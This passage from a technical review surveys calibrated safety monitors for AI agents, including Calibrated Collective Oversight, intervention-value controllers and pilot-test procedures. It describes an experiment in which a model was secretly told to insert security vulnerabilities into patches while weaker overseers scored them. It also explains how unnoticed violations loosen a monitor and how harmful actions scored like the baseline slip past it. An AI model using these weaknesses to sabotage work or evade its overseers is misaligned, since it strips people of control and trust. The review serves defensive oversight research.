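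3. It updates a working error rate, $\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - e_t)$.
4. It sets the new margin so that a share $\alpha_{t+1}$ of all past shortfalls would exceed it.
5. It hands control to the backup if the danger estimate for the agent's next action, plus the margin, is above a limit.

In the car experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\eta$ was 0.05. Each error therefore lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the margin, and each step without an error raises the rate by 0.01. Five errors in a row bring the working rate from 0.2 to 0, at which point the margin becomes infinite and the backup takes over.

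The theorem behind ACoFi limits the average error rate over $T$ steps, whatever happens in the environment:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the working rate starts at 0.2, the right-hand side is $17/T$, so at most 21.7% of the steps in a 1,000-step run are errors.

An error here is a disagreement between two of the monitor's own estimates, not a collision. The shortfalls in SAILR's condition are similar. The distance to the nearest obstacle ties the second estimate to reality, but a critic that fails to detect a hazard may show no error until the robot is almost touching it. Huriot and colleagues describe the guarantee as soft rather than hard.

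They also conclude that, in the long run, at least $1-\alpha$ of the steps on which the agent keeps control will satisfy the safety limit. This doesn't follow, because the theorem averages over all steps and the errors may be concentrated on the agent's steps. If the backup controls 424 of 1,000 steps and all 200 permitted errors fall on the other 576, the error rate on the agent's steps is 35%.

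The experiments compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold applied to the same critic. In the first four rows, a simulated car drove for about 600 steps. The last row shows a harder task with camera images and 1,000 steps. "Unsafe" means that the critic rated the state as too dangerous.

| Setting | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Backup steps, fixed | Backup steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
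| Same dynamics as in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random changes in speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random changes in steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |
| Harder task | 140.1 | 36.0 | 435.0 | 424.4 |

In the first four settings, ACoFi stepped in more often, so a stricter fixed threshold might have done as well. The last row is better evidence for adapting the margin. The two monitors used the backup about equally often, but ACoFi had about a quarter as many unsafe steps, so it must have stepped in at better moments. However, the agent reached only about 1.2 goals per run with either monitor, compared with 5.9 on its own.

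On this task, $\alpha$ did not directly set the rate of unsafe steps. Setting the target $\alpha$ to 0.5 led to 5.4% unsafe steps, and setting it to 0.1 led to 2.0%. A designer who needs a particular rate would have to find the right $\alpha$ by testing.

### Calibrating decisions by their outcomes

*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) drops the prediction margin and adjusts the system's caution directly. After each decision, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, then becomes more cautious if the loss was high and less cautious if it was low.

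The guarantee requires the decisions to be *eventually safe*. This means that if the system stays at or above some level of caution for $K$ steps, its average loss over those steps is acceptably low. The condition allows $K$ steps because some systems, such as a fast-moving robot, can't get clear of people in a single step. Lekeufack and colleagues point out that a safe decision may not exist and that the designer needs domain knowledge to establish one.

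In one experiment, a simulated robot moved among recorded pedestrians. The update kept the robot's average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. When the step size was too small, the robot collided with people. The average can still be two metres despite a collision, because time spent far from people can offset it.

A related method sets the level of caution before deployment, if the designer can replay tasks in a sandbox at different settings. To keep the harm rate to at most 5% using 1,000 replayed tasks, the designer picks the loosest setting at which no more than 49 of them end in harm. The method assumes that new tasks are exchangeable with the replayed ones and that loosening the setting never prevents harm.

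### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply Conformal Decision Theory to language-model agents. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), chooses among several candidate actions, one of which is a safe baseline $a_0$ such as doing nothing. Several *overseers*, which can be weaker models, score each candidate. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the baseline's:

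$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

CCO picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda\,\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own rating of how useful the action is and $\Delta$ is the action's penalty. An action beats the baseline only if its advantage in usefulness exceeds $\lambda$ times its penalty, so a higher $\lambda$ makes CCO more cautious. The penalty uses absolute differences, so CCO also penalizes actions that the overseers think are better than the baseline.

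After each action, CCO observes the loss $\ell_t$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe step in the simplest case, and updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a violation raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe steps cancel one violation, so the update leads to a violation rate of one in 20.

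CCO is eventually safe if the baseline never causes a loss and every other action has a penalty above zero. There is then a value $\bar\lambda$ from which CCO always chooses the baseline. The bound on the average loss takes only a few lines. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\lambda_T - \lambda_0 = \eta \sum_t (\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Above $\bar\lambda$ there are no losses, so $\lambda$ can't rise any further, and a single update adds at most $\eta$. If $\lambda$ starts no higher than $\bar\lambda + \eta$, it therefore never exceeds that value. Rearranging gives

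$$\text{average loss} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary chooses.

### Violations return every 20 steps

Suppose the agent always has the same harmful action available. It is 0.4 more useful than the baseline and has a penalty of 1, so CCO blocks it whenever $\lambda$ is at least 0.4. If $\lambda$ starts at 0, the update produces this sequence:

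| Steps | $\lambda$ before the step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0, 0.095, 0.190, 0.285, 0.380 | Violation each time |
| 6–21 | 0.475, falling to 0.400 | Baseline |
| 22 | 0.395 | Violation |
| 23–41 | 0.490, falling to 0.400 | Baseline |
| 42 | 0.395 | Violation, and again every 20 steps |

After 1,000 steps there have been 54 violations, and the theorem allows 55. The average is close to its target, but the system keeps repeating a mistake it could have stopped making after the first five violations. The update treats a successful block and a harmless situation alike, because both have a loss of 0. Each block therefore loosens the monitor slightly, until the harmful action gets through again.

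Periods without harmful actions can be worse. If the same system starts at $\lambda = 0$ and takes 1,000 harmless steps, $\lambda$ falls to −5, and the next 57 harmful actions in a row get through. While $\lambda$ is negative, the formula even rewards actions for differing from the baseline in the overseers' scores. Overman and Bayati prevent this in their coding experiment by never letting $\lambda$ fall below 0. In the example, this floor would let at most five harmful actions in a row through. The bound still holds because the floor can only make the system more cautious.

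### Errors in the overseers' scores

Suppose overseer $i$'s scores are off by at most $\sigma_i$, and these limits add up to $\sigma$. Overman and Bayati prove that the penalty is then off by at most $2\sigma$, because each overseer may misjudge both the action and the baseline. Let $B$ be the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the baseline, and $\kappa^\star$ the smallest penalty that any harmful action would have without errors. If $\kappa^\star > 2\sigma$, CCO blocks every harmful action once

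$$\lambda \ge \frac{B}{\kappa^\star - 2\sigma}.$$

For example, with $B = 1$, $\kappa^\star = 1$ and ten overseers, the safe threshold is 1 if there are no errors. If each overseer can be off by 0.02, then $\sigma = 0.2$ and the threshold rises to 1.67. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at 0, the number of violations that the theorem allows on top of the 5% rises from 11 to about 18. This increase is the same however long the run is, whereas in SAILR's bound the effect of an error grows with the length of the run. CCO avoids that growth because it detects its violations and corrects for them.

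But if each overseer can be off by 0.05, $2\sigma$ equals $\kappa^\star$ and there may be no safe threshold. A harmful action could receive exactly the baseline's scores and so have no penalty, in which case no value of $\lambda$ would block it. Each time it did damage, $\lambda$ would rise and CCO would block more of the other actions, but not this one.

### Tests on code and text games

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on 300 real software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. For each issue, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half of the time, the prompt for the highest-effort patch included a secret instruction to insert a security vulnerability. The lowest-effort patch was always honest and served as the baseline. Ten overseers, all instances of the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, each saw the patch and four random files from the project.

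| Target rate $\alpha$ | Vulnerable patches accepted | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 43 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.25 | 63 | 59 |
| No oversight | 165 | 87 |

The violation rate followed the target closely. But few software companies would find CCO worthwhile at $\alpha = 0.05$, where it solved only seven more issues than the baseline and accepted 15 vulnerable patches.

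Meeting the target also doesn't show that the overseers can recognise a vulnerability. Even if their scores were random, the update would raise $\lambda$ until CCO chose the baseline often enough to meet the target. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-5.4 models and a 5% target, the violation rate was 7.1% with one overseer and 4.7% with ten. The share of useful work that CCO preserves is a better indication of how well the overseers recognise vulnerabilities. In a simpler version, where 30% of tasks included an attempt at sabotage, CCO with a 5% target stopped 79% of the attempts but chose the baseline in 66% of all tasks.

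CCO stayed close to its 5% target for violations when sabotage became more common. In a test where the sabotage rate rose from 20% to 80% for 100 tasks, CCO's violation rate during those tasks was 6.1%. The rate was 18.2% for a majority vote of the overseers with an acceptance threshold refitted after each task.

The second benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, consists of text games in which players can gain rewards by lying, stealing or hurting others. A language model counted the ethical violations in every available action. CCO used the action with the fewest as its baseline, and the loss was the number of violations above that minimum. In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2% and the reward from 435 to 332. These conditions were much easier than real use, because the baseline was safe by definition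 and the system had the information to avoid every counted violation before it acted.

### Harm that nobody reports

In both experiments, the update received the loss after every action, but in a real software project, a hidden vulnerability may go unnoticed for months. Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to late and noisy reports. If every loss becomes known within $D$ steps, the bound on the average loss rises by only $D/T$. Unlike systematic errors, random errors in the reports cancel out over time.

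If reviewers notice only half of all violations, the true rate settles at about 10%, because the update holds the *reported* rate at 5%. If they notice one in five, the true rate settles at about 25%. Each unnoticed violation counts as a safe step and loosens the monitor. A designer can estimate the share of violations that reviewers notice by planting known ones in a sandbox and counting how many the reviewers report.

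### Limiting false interventions

The same kind of reasoning can limit false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot's failure alarm on successful runs only, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs trigger it. According to the paper, this limit holds only approximately for tasks not used in the calibration.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, use a betting argument to decide when to stop a coding agent that is likely to fail. Their monitor learns simple rules from past runs, such as "the agent repeated an earlier action and the tool returned an error". At each step, $X_t$ is 1 if any rule applies and 0 otherwise. The evidence for stopping starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

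$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}},$$

where $p_0$ is a reference rate for how often the rules apply in successful runs and $\lambda$ is now the size of the bet. The monitor stops the agent when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha$.

If the rules apply with a probability of at most $p_0$ at each step, the evidence doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts with one dollar in a game that gives them no advantage has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the chance of wrongly stopping such a run is likewise at most 1%, however many times the monitor checks, so false alarms no longer add up over a long session.

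In the experiment, $p_0$ was 0.78 and $\lambda$ about 0.33. A step on which a rule applies therefore raises the evidence by 6.5%, and any other step lowers it by 23%. Even if a rule applied at every step, the evidence would take 73 steps to reach 100. Such a monitor can reduce the amount of computation used, but it is far too slow to stop a single destructive command.

Chen and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 runs of a coding agent. It stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, and it saved 34% of the tokens. The false-stop rate of 13.6% is slightly above the intended limit of 11%. That limit is the sum of the 1% from betting and a 10% allowance for successful runs in which the rules apply unusually often. With 22 successful runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 35%.

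The paper also proves an upper limit on the false-stop rate that accounts for the monitor having learned its rules from limited data. The proof assumes that future runs resemble past ones and that removing one training run changes the monitor little. With the 34 successful runs in the training data, the limit at 90% confidence is 100% in the simplest case that Chen and colleagues work out, so the measured rate is more useful evidence.

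Calibrating the threshold can't add information that the danger estimates lack. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found that a single calibrated threshold on the output of a separate checking model is simple and effective, but that the quality of that output limits how well the monitor works.

### When a long-run average is enough

Keeping the average violation rate on target doesn't make a monitor reliable at any given moment, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out. A monitor that blocked everything on 95% of steps and nothing on the rest would keep violations to 5% or less without using a danger estimate.

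Enforcing the average error rate too tightly can make a good threshold worse. Gui and colleagues consider the case where conditions are stable. With a perfect fixed threshold and a 5% error rate, the number of errors in 10,000 steps would typically differ from 500 by about 22 by chance. An adaptive update with a constant step size of 0.1, on scores between 0 and 1, is guaranteed to keep the number within 11 of 500. It can do this only by repeatedly moving the threshold away from the correct value to offset chance variation. Steps that shrink over time let the threshold settle, but the monitor then responds more slowly when conditions change.

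A limit on the average is useful where violations are frequent, people notice them quickly, and each one does little harm. A company might accept that 5% of an agent's runs waste computing time, or that 2% of its drafts need correcting before anyone sends them. Such a limit is also a reasonable way to control how often the monitor interrupts users for confirmation, because their answers show which interruptions were unnecessary.

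For irreversible harm, the method fails at the first violation. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database, raising $\lambda$ afterwards doesn't bring it back. Overman and Bayati say that CCO is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Choosing a tiny $\alpha$ has limited benefit, because the theorem allows for extra violations at the start whatever the value of $\alpha$. The allowance is five violations in the earlier example. With $\alpha = 0$, the monitor never loosens, but it still lets the harmful action through four times before $\lambda$ reaches 0.4. Starting at 0.4 would prevent all four, but the designer would have to know that value in advance, and the calibration is meant to find it.

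The guarantee also depends on how safe the baseline is. Refusing to continue is usually harmless for a chatbot, but stopping a coding agent halfway through a database update may leave the data in a worse state than either finishing or never starting. If the baseline causes losses, more caution may not reduce them, and the monitor can keep getting stricter without improving safety.

A designer can still use adaptive thresholds in a system with some irreversible risks by keeping those risks out of the update. Fixed rules can block commands that destroy data without a backup, whatever the value of $\lambda$. For everything else, the update can adjust $\lambda$ above a floor that the designer has tested. The update can also use near misses, such as a deletion that can be undone from a snapshot. The guarantee then limits the rate of near misses, and the designer must separately estimate how often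 a near miss becomes a disaster.

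## Testing whether stepping in improves the outcome

The formula for the threshold assumes that stepping in always prevents the harm. But the backup may fail too, or it may interrupt a run that was about to succeed. Even an accurate danger estimate reveals neither problem, because it predicts only what happens if the agent continues. To learn what stepping in changes, a designer has to compare outcomes with and without it.

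### Failure risk and intervention value

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang and colleagues define the two quantities that designers tend to confuse. Let $h$ be the record of a run so far, and let $U_a(h)$ be how well the run turns out, costs included, if the system now takes option $a$. The options might be to continue, to hand over to a stronger model or to quit. $Q_a(h)$ is the expected value of $U_a(h)$. Then

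$$p_{\text{fail}}(h) = \Pr\big(U_{\text{continue}}(h) \le 0\big), \qquad \tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h).$$

$Q_i(h)$ is the intervention value of option $i$, and $\tau_i(h)$ is its advantage over continuing. A high advantage is good here, whereas in SAILR's rule it meant added danger. If the only alternative to continuing is one intervention, the monitor should step in when $\tau_i$ is positive. With more options, it should take the one with the highest $Q$.

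The failure probability is enough to decide when to step in if the backup works equally well in every run, as the cost formula assumed. But if the backup can rescue only some of the runs with a given risk, any threshold on that risk leads to the wrong decision for some of them.

Recalibration doesn't help, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. For a score $g$ and any strictly increasing correction $T$,

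$$T(g(h)) > T(t) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(h) > t.$$

A designer who is free to choose the threshold therefore has the same set of possible monitors before and after the correction.

### Replaying a run and trying every option

To get the outcomes that ordinary logs lack, Zhang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a household-task text game that a program can replay exactly. They replayed a run up to a decision point, checked that the replay matched the original, and then tried three options from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to the game's built-in planner, and quitting.

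A solved task scored 1, a failed task −1, and quitting 0. Handing over to the planner subtracted 0.05, and each further step subtracted 0.01. If the agent would fail after ten more steps (−1.10) and the planner would succeed after six (0.89), handing over is best. If the planner would fail too, quitting is best. A controller's *regret* is the average gap between the best option's score and the score of the option it chose.

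The main experiment changed only what the controller learned to predict. It kept the same 26 input features, learning algorithm (a random forest) and procedure for choosing thresholds. A second test used decision points spread across each run.

| What the controller learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
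| Value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the planner would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Value of handing over | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Value of continuing and of handing over, separately | 0.069 | 0.095 |

Predicting the value of handing over, instead of the agent's failure, cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094. Better thresholds on the failure score could not have achieved this, because decision points that called for handing over and those that called for quitting were mixed all along the scale. Among decision points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best for 46% and quitting for 48%.

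The near-perfect recalibration of the agents' self-reported confidence left regret at 0.318. Isotonic regression, a different correction that can give several scores the same value, raised regret from 0.358 to 0.462 when applied to the failure score.

The planner is an unusually good backup because a task it can't solve often can't be rescued, so its predicted success is a good guide to both when to hand over and when to quit. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the planner after two steps, predicting the value of handing over led to more regret (0.316) than predicting failure (0.232). Predicting both values still reduced regret, to 0.106. These figures come from only six small runs, but they suggest that a designer with a weak backup should estimate both values.

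### A live test on 300 tasks

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the planner with GPT-5.4 and let the controllers run live on 300 new tasks. After a handover, GPT-5.4 finished the task.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Tasks handed over | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 24.0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40.0% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Controller using the failure score | 37.3% | 48.0% | −0.146 |
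| Controller trained on each option's outcomes | 45.0% | 35.0% | 0.020 |
| Quit after the first step | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |

The controller trained on outcomes solved more tasks with fewer handovers. It also beat handing over every time, which is possible because GPT-5.4 sometimes failed on tasks that the original agent would have solved. But the test penalized failures so heavily that quitting at once (last row) was almost as good as the best controller. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the difference of 0.030. They also can't say how much of the gain came from better handovers and how much from quitting at better times.

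The gains were small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the backup had the same model redo its answer with a tool. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on school maths problems and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The second difference could be due to chance. To test whether the weak backup was the cause, the researchers recalculated the results as if it always gave the right answer. The gain on maths then rose from 0.028 to 0.127, but the gain on HotpotQA rose only from 0.043 to 0.052. A better backup might therefore make a trained controller worthwhile for the maths problems, but on HotpotQA the failure score may already contain most of the useful information.

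Testing both continuing and handing over took about twice as long as testing continuing alone. In a version with four options, running only a quarter of the extra trials kept 92% of the gain. The method needs an environment the designer can restore to an earlier state, such as a game, a simulator or a sandboxed copy of a server.

### The disruption–recovery condition

A designer who can't replay runs can still compare whole tasks with and without the monitor. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, call a task a *recovery* if it fails without the monitor and succeeds with it, and a *disruption* if the reverse happens. Let $p$ be the failure rate without the monitor, $r$ the share of those failures that become recoveries, and $d$ the share of successes that become disruptions. The success rate changes by

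$$pr - (1-p)d.$$

This is positive when $pr + pd > d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

The monitor's accuracy affects $r$ and $d$, but so does the quality of the backup. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, separate the two for a monitor that restarts the agent from the beginning. Suppose it stops 90% of the runs that would fail and 10% of those that would succeed, and a restart succeeds with probability $s$. Then $r = 0.9s$ and $d = 0.1(1-s)$. If half of all runs fail, the success rate changes by

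$$0.5 \times 0.9s - 0.5 \times 0.1(1-s) = 0.5s - 0.05.$$

The monitor classifies 90% of runs correctly whatever $s$ is, but it lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if restarts never work ($s = 0$) and raises it by 35 points if they work 80% of the time ($s = 0.8$). Even a perfect monitor could raise the success rate by at most $0.5s$. The calculation holds for a single task and assumes that the restart's success doesn't depend on how the first attempt went. Across a mixture of tasks, those that set off the alarm are often hard, so a restart is also less likely to work on them.

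Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, using the language model Qwen3-8B as the agent. They estimated $p = 0.89$, $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$, so the failure rate had to exceed

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12 + 0.56} \approx 0.82.$$

Stepping in improved the outcome. The formula predicts a gain of $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 = 0.045$, or 4.5 points, and the best variant in the pilot gained 4.7 points.

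Stepping in helped on ALFWorld because there were far more failures to recover than successes to disrupt, so recoveries (about 10.7% of tasks) outnumbered disruptions (about 6.2%). The paper instead attributes the gains to $d/r$ being below 1, but its own rates give $0.56/0.12 \approx 4.7$. Its guidelines advise against stepping in mid-run when $d/r$ exceeds 1, so following them would have ruled out the monitor on ALFWorld, even though it helped there.

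The estimate of $d$ is based on very few successes. The reported rates match 150 runs in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times, and the monitor disrupted 9 of those successes and recovered 16 of the 134 failures. If the monitor had no real effect, at least 16 of the 25 changed outcomes would be recoveries about 11% of the time.

In the full test on 202 tasks, the best of four variants raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The p-value was 0.014, or 0.056 after multiplying by four to correct for picking the best variant. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as evidence only of the effect's direction.

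### An accurate critic that cost 26 points

The monitor in these experiments was a small language model, called a critic, that predicted whether the agent would fail its task. Its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.94, meaning that it scored a random failing example as riskier than a random successful one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the predicted risk exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that the action might lead to failure.

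Vasudev and colleagues tested both responses on 100 HotpotQA questions, with and without recalibrating the critic.

| Agent | Critic's AUROC | Success without the critic | Success with the critic (four variants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.982 | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.966 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.897 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |

MiniMax lost 26 points with one of the rollback variants and more with the warnings. All the disruptions the researchers analysed began in the agent's first two steps, on questions it would have answered correctly straight away. For example, Qwen immediately answered "Gweilo" without the critic when asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. With the critic, it reconsidered its answer after three interventions and finally gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, which was marked wrong. Interventions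 also led to further interventions. The share of questions MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1% because it ran out of permitted steps.

Qwen gave fewer correct answers with the critic than without it at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9, so tuning the threshold didn't solve the problem. Intervening at random moments, as often as the critic did, gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% for the critic. Most of the harm therefore came from interrupting the agent rather than from choosing the wrong moments.

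Waiting until after the fifth step to intervene reduced the loss on HotpotQA, with 53% of answers correct. But the same delay removed the benefit on ALFWorld, where the success rate was 4.3% with late rollbacks and 5.8% with late warnings, no better than the agent alone. A designer therefore has to test the timing on the intended tasks.

The published rates are not safe to reuse for another system. An appendix table lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries for MiniMax across HotpotQA and a second benchmark. Those counts would leave the success rate almost unchanged, which doesn't fit the losses of 26 points or more that the paper reports elsewhere.

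### Recognising hard tasks instead of failing runs

A monitor can also have a high AUROC without detecting which runs are failing. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that rates every attempt at the first task as 10% risky and every attempt at the second as 90% risky has an AUROC of 0.90. But it uses no information from the attempt itself, so it can't tell which attempts at a given task will fail.

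In the datasets the researchers studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the AUROC were between different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only past failure rates scored 0.945 on one dataset. When the researchers compared attempts by the same agent at the same task, monitors that used the early steps scored between 0.50 and 0.55. In their simulations, stopping runs early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

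Vasudev and colleagues' critic may have benefited from this effect, since its test examples came from only 21 tasks. Knowing which tasks are hard helps in deciding which model should attempt them, but is little help in deciding whether to interrupt an attempt already under way.

### When the monitor overrates its backup

A monitor can also be wrong about what its backup can do. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor and a backup together for a simulated car steered by a language model. Their system, ReGuard, estimates how close the car will come to a crash if it takes the proposed action and then drives as safely as possible. ReGuard steps in at the last moment when it estimates that the backup can still prevent a crash, so it steps in too late if it overestimates the backup.

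When the backup drove all the time, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version given the exact positions of the car and the obstacles succeeded in 85.2% and failed in 13.2%. GPT-5, prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5%.

ReGuard raised false alarms on 1% of the actions its backup could recover from, but missed 44% of those it could not recover from. The paper reports this as a true positive rate of 0.99 and a true negative rate of 0.56, where "positive" means *safe*. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its backup's ability to recover.

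Two features of the method may contribute. The training target assumes that the best-rated action comes next, which favours actions whose safety the critic overrates. In use, the backup samples from a blend of the safety values and an ordinary language model's preferences rather than always taking the best-rated action, so its policy differs slightly from the one the critic was trained to evaluate.

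Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. Suppose a car moves one metre per step and needs four metres to steer around an obstacle. The action that makes the crash unavoidable comes several steps before the action that causes it, but only the later one is labelled "dangerous". A monitor that learned these labels perfectly would still raise the alarm too late.

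In the tests, the monitor that stepped in late gained little from a good backup. One backup had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove from the start, but it couldn't rescue cars that were already too close to an obstacle. With "stop" as the backup, the monitor had the lowest failure rate of all, but its success rate was no better than the unprotected agent's. The failure rate was low because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. A real car doesn't stop instantly, so a designer who counts a halt as safe needs to check what happens after it.

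If the backup is advice to a person, its value also depends on whether the person follows it. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, and the researchers supplied the correct manoeuvre so the test covered only the wording of the advice. The advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who ignored any advice that didn't sound urgent.

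### The false alarms that a robot can afford

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis et al., 2026) applied the replay method to simulated robot arms, with 128,340 trials from saved states. It examined 66 failed runs by one robot controller for any moment from which the robot still had at least an even chance of success. Only 14 runs had such a moment if the controller simply continued, but 33 did if the robot first followed a fixed recovery routine of pausing, retracting the arm and starting again. With a deliberately weakened controller, the same routine reduced the number from 50 of 51 failed runs to 43. Whether a situation is recoverable therefore depends partly on the backup.

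They also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can afford if its response is to stop the robot and reset the task. Their cost model values a typical successful run of 97 steps at a tenth of a reset. A failed run lasts 220 steps and so wastes about 0.227 resets' worth of time. With a failure rate of 13.7%, a monitor that caught every failure at the first step would save

$$0.137 \times 0.227 \approx 0.031$$

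resets per run. A false alarm costs one reset plus about 0.30 for the new attempt. If a share $f$ of the other 86.3% of runs trigger one, the monitor breaks even when

$$0.863 \times f \times 1.30 = 0.031,$$

which gives $f \approx 2.8\%$. Depending on the controller and on when the false alarms happen, the researchers' limits for a perfect detector range from 2.0% to 3.3%.

The real monitors did worse. One raised the alarm if the arm had stopped making progress. It caught 88% of failures, but on average not until step 133, so late that a false-alarm rate above 1.0% would outweigh the benefit. Its threshold was meant to allow 5% but allowed 7.25%, so each completed task took 0.08 more resets than with no monitor. Using the recovery routine instead of a reset cut this increase to a third or less, but no monitor showed a clear benefit on the two main sets of tasks.

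Standard tests of prediction and timing favoured these monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but in the 15 comparisons of cost, no monitor was clearly better than never stepping in. The prediction scores were good partly because every failure was a timeout, so counting the steps in a finished run gave a perfect AUROC.

The limit of about 3% is also low because the failures are timeouts, and stopping one early saves only some time. Stopping early would be far more valuable if it prevented a failure that could break the robot or injure someone, so this limit should not be used for monitors that prevent physical damage.

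### Learning when to steer

Newer methods train the monitor on the effects of its interventions. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried four kinds of help in 1,864 runs by language-model agents, at every step except the last. The help was a message in the agent's context, such as a reflection on the goal or advice based on past failures. They let each of the roughly 82,000 resulting continuations run to the end.

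The signals that best predicted failure were not the best at finding the step where help would work. The rankings of the signals on these two tasks were unrelated for one agent and roughly opposite for the other. Helping at the agent's first mistake wasn't ideal either. In failed runs that could still be rescued, the most useful steps for intervening were in the middle of the run, but the first mistake a judge identified was usually in the last third.

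The monitor VoS (Value of Steering) learns to predict how much the final score would change with help at a given step. The designer separately limits how many successful runs it disturbs, by setting the threshold so that the monitor would have intervened in at most, say, 10% of the successful training runs. This limit is not guaranteed to hold on new tasks.

VoS improved on the unaided agent in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. With the budget raised to 100%, its gain was smaller in nine of them. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, one agent completed 69.0% of tasks unaided. When VoS reviewed completed runs and chose a step to return to, the rate rose to 73.4%, compared with 69.3% for a version trained to predict failure. When both had to decide during the run, the rates were 73.6% and 72.5%, a difference within the variation between test splits. The choice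 of training target may therefore matter less for a monitor that acts during the run than for one that reviews completed runs.

VoS needs a new set of trial continuations for each agent, type of task and kind of help. It also needs the agent's token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

Other recent methods try to intervene less often. Duan, Jia and Chen (2026) found in *When to Intervene?* that agents frequently correct their own mistakes, so their method predicts whether an agent will correct an error and intervenes only when it predicts that the agent won't. *Sentry* (2026) tested showing agents lessons from past failures. Showing the lessons all the time did more harm than good on average, while showing the same lessons only after the system had diagnosed a failure worked better. Chen and colleagues, whose betting rule limits how often a monitor wrongly stops a run,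 train the monitor with that limit built in. They still train it to predict whether the run will fail, which is sufficient for saving computation on hopeless runs but not for choosing between several kinds of help.

### A pilot test

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching a monitor on. A more informative version has six steps.

1. **Fix the whole system.** Choose the monitor, threshold, backup and maximum number of interventions, and draw tasks from the expected use. Changing any of these during the pilot mixes results from different systems.
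2. **Run each task once with the monitor and twice without it.** The two unmonitored runs show how often outcomes change by chance.
3. **Count recoveries and disruptions, and weigh them.** If a recovery prevents harm worth $H$ and a disruption costs $L$, the monitor is worthwhile when $prH > (1-p)dL$. Record separately the runs that end in a halt or a handover.
4. **Replay from the alarms where possible.** Restore the state just before each alarm and try every available option several times, including continuing. Do the same at random points without an alarm, to find cases where the monitor should have stepped in.
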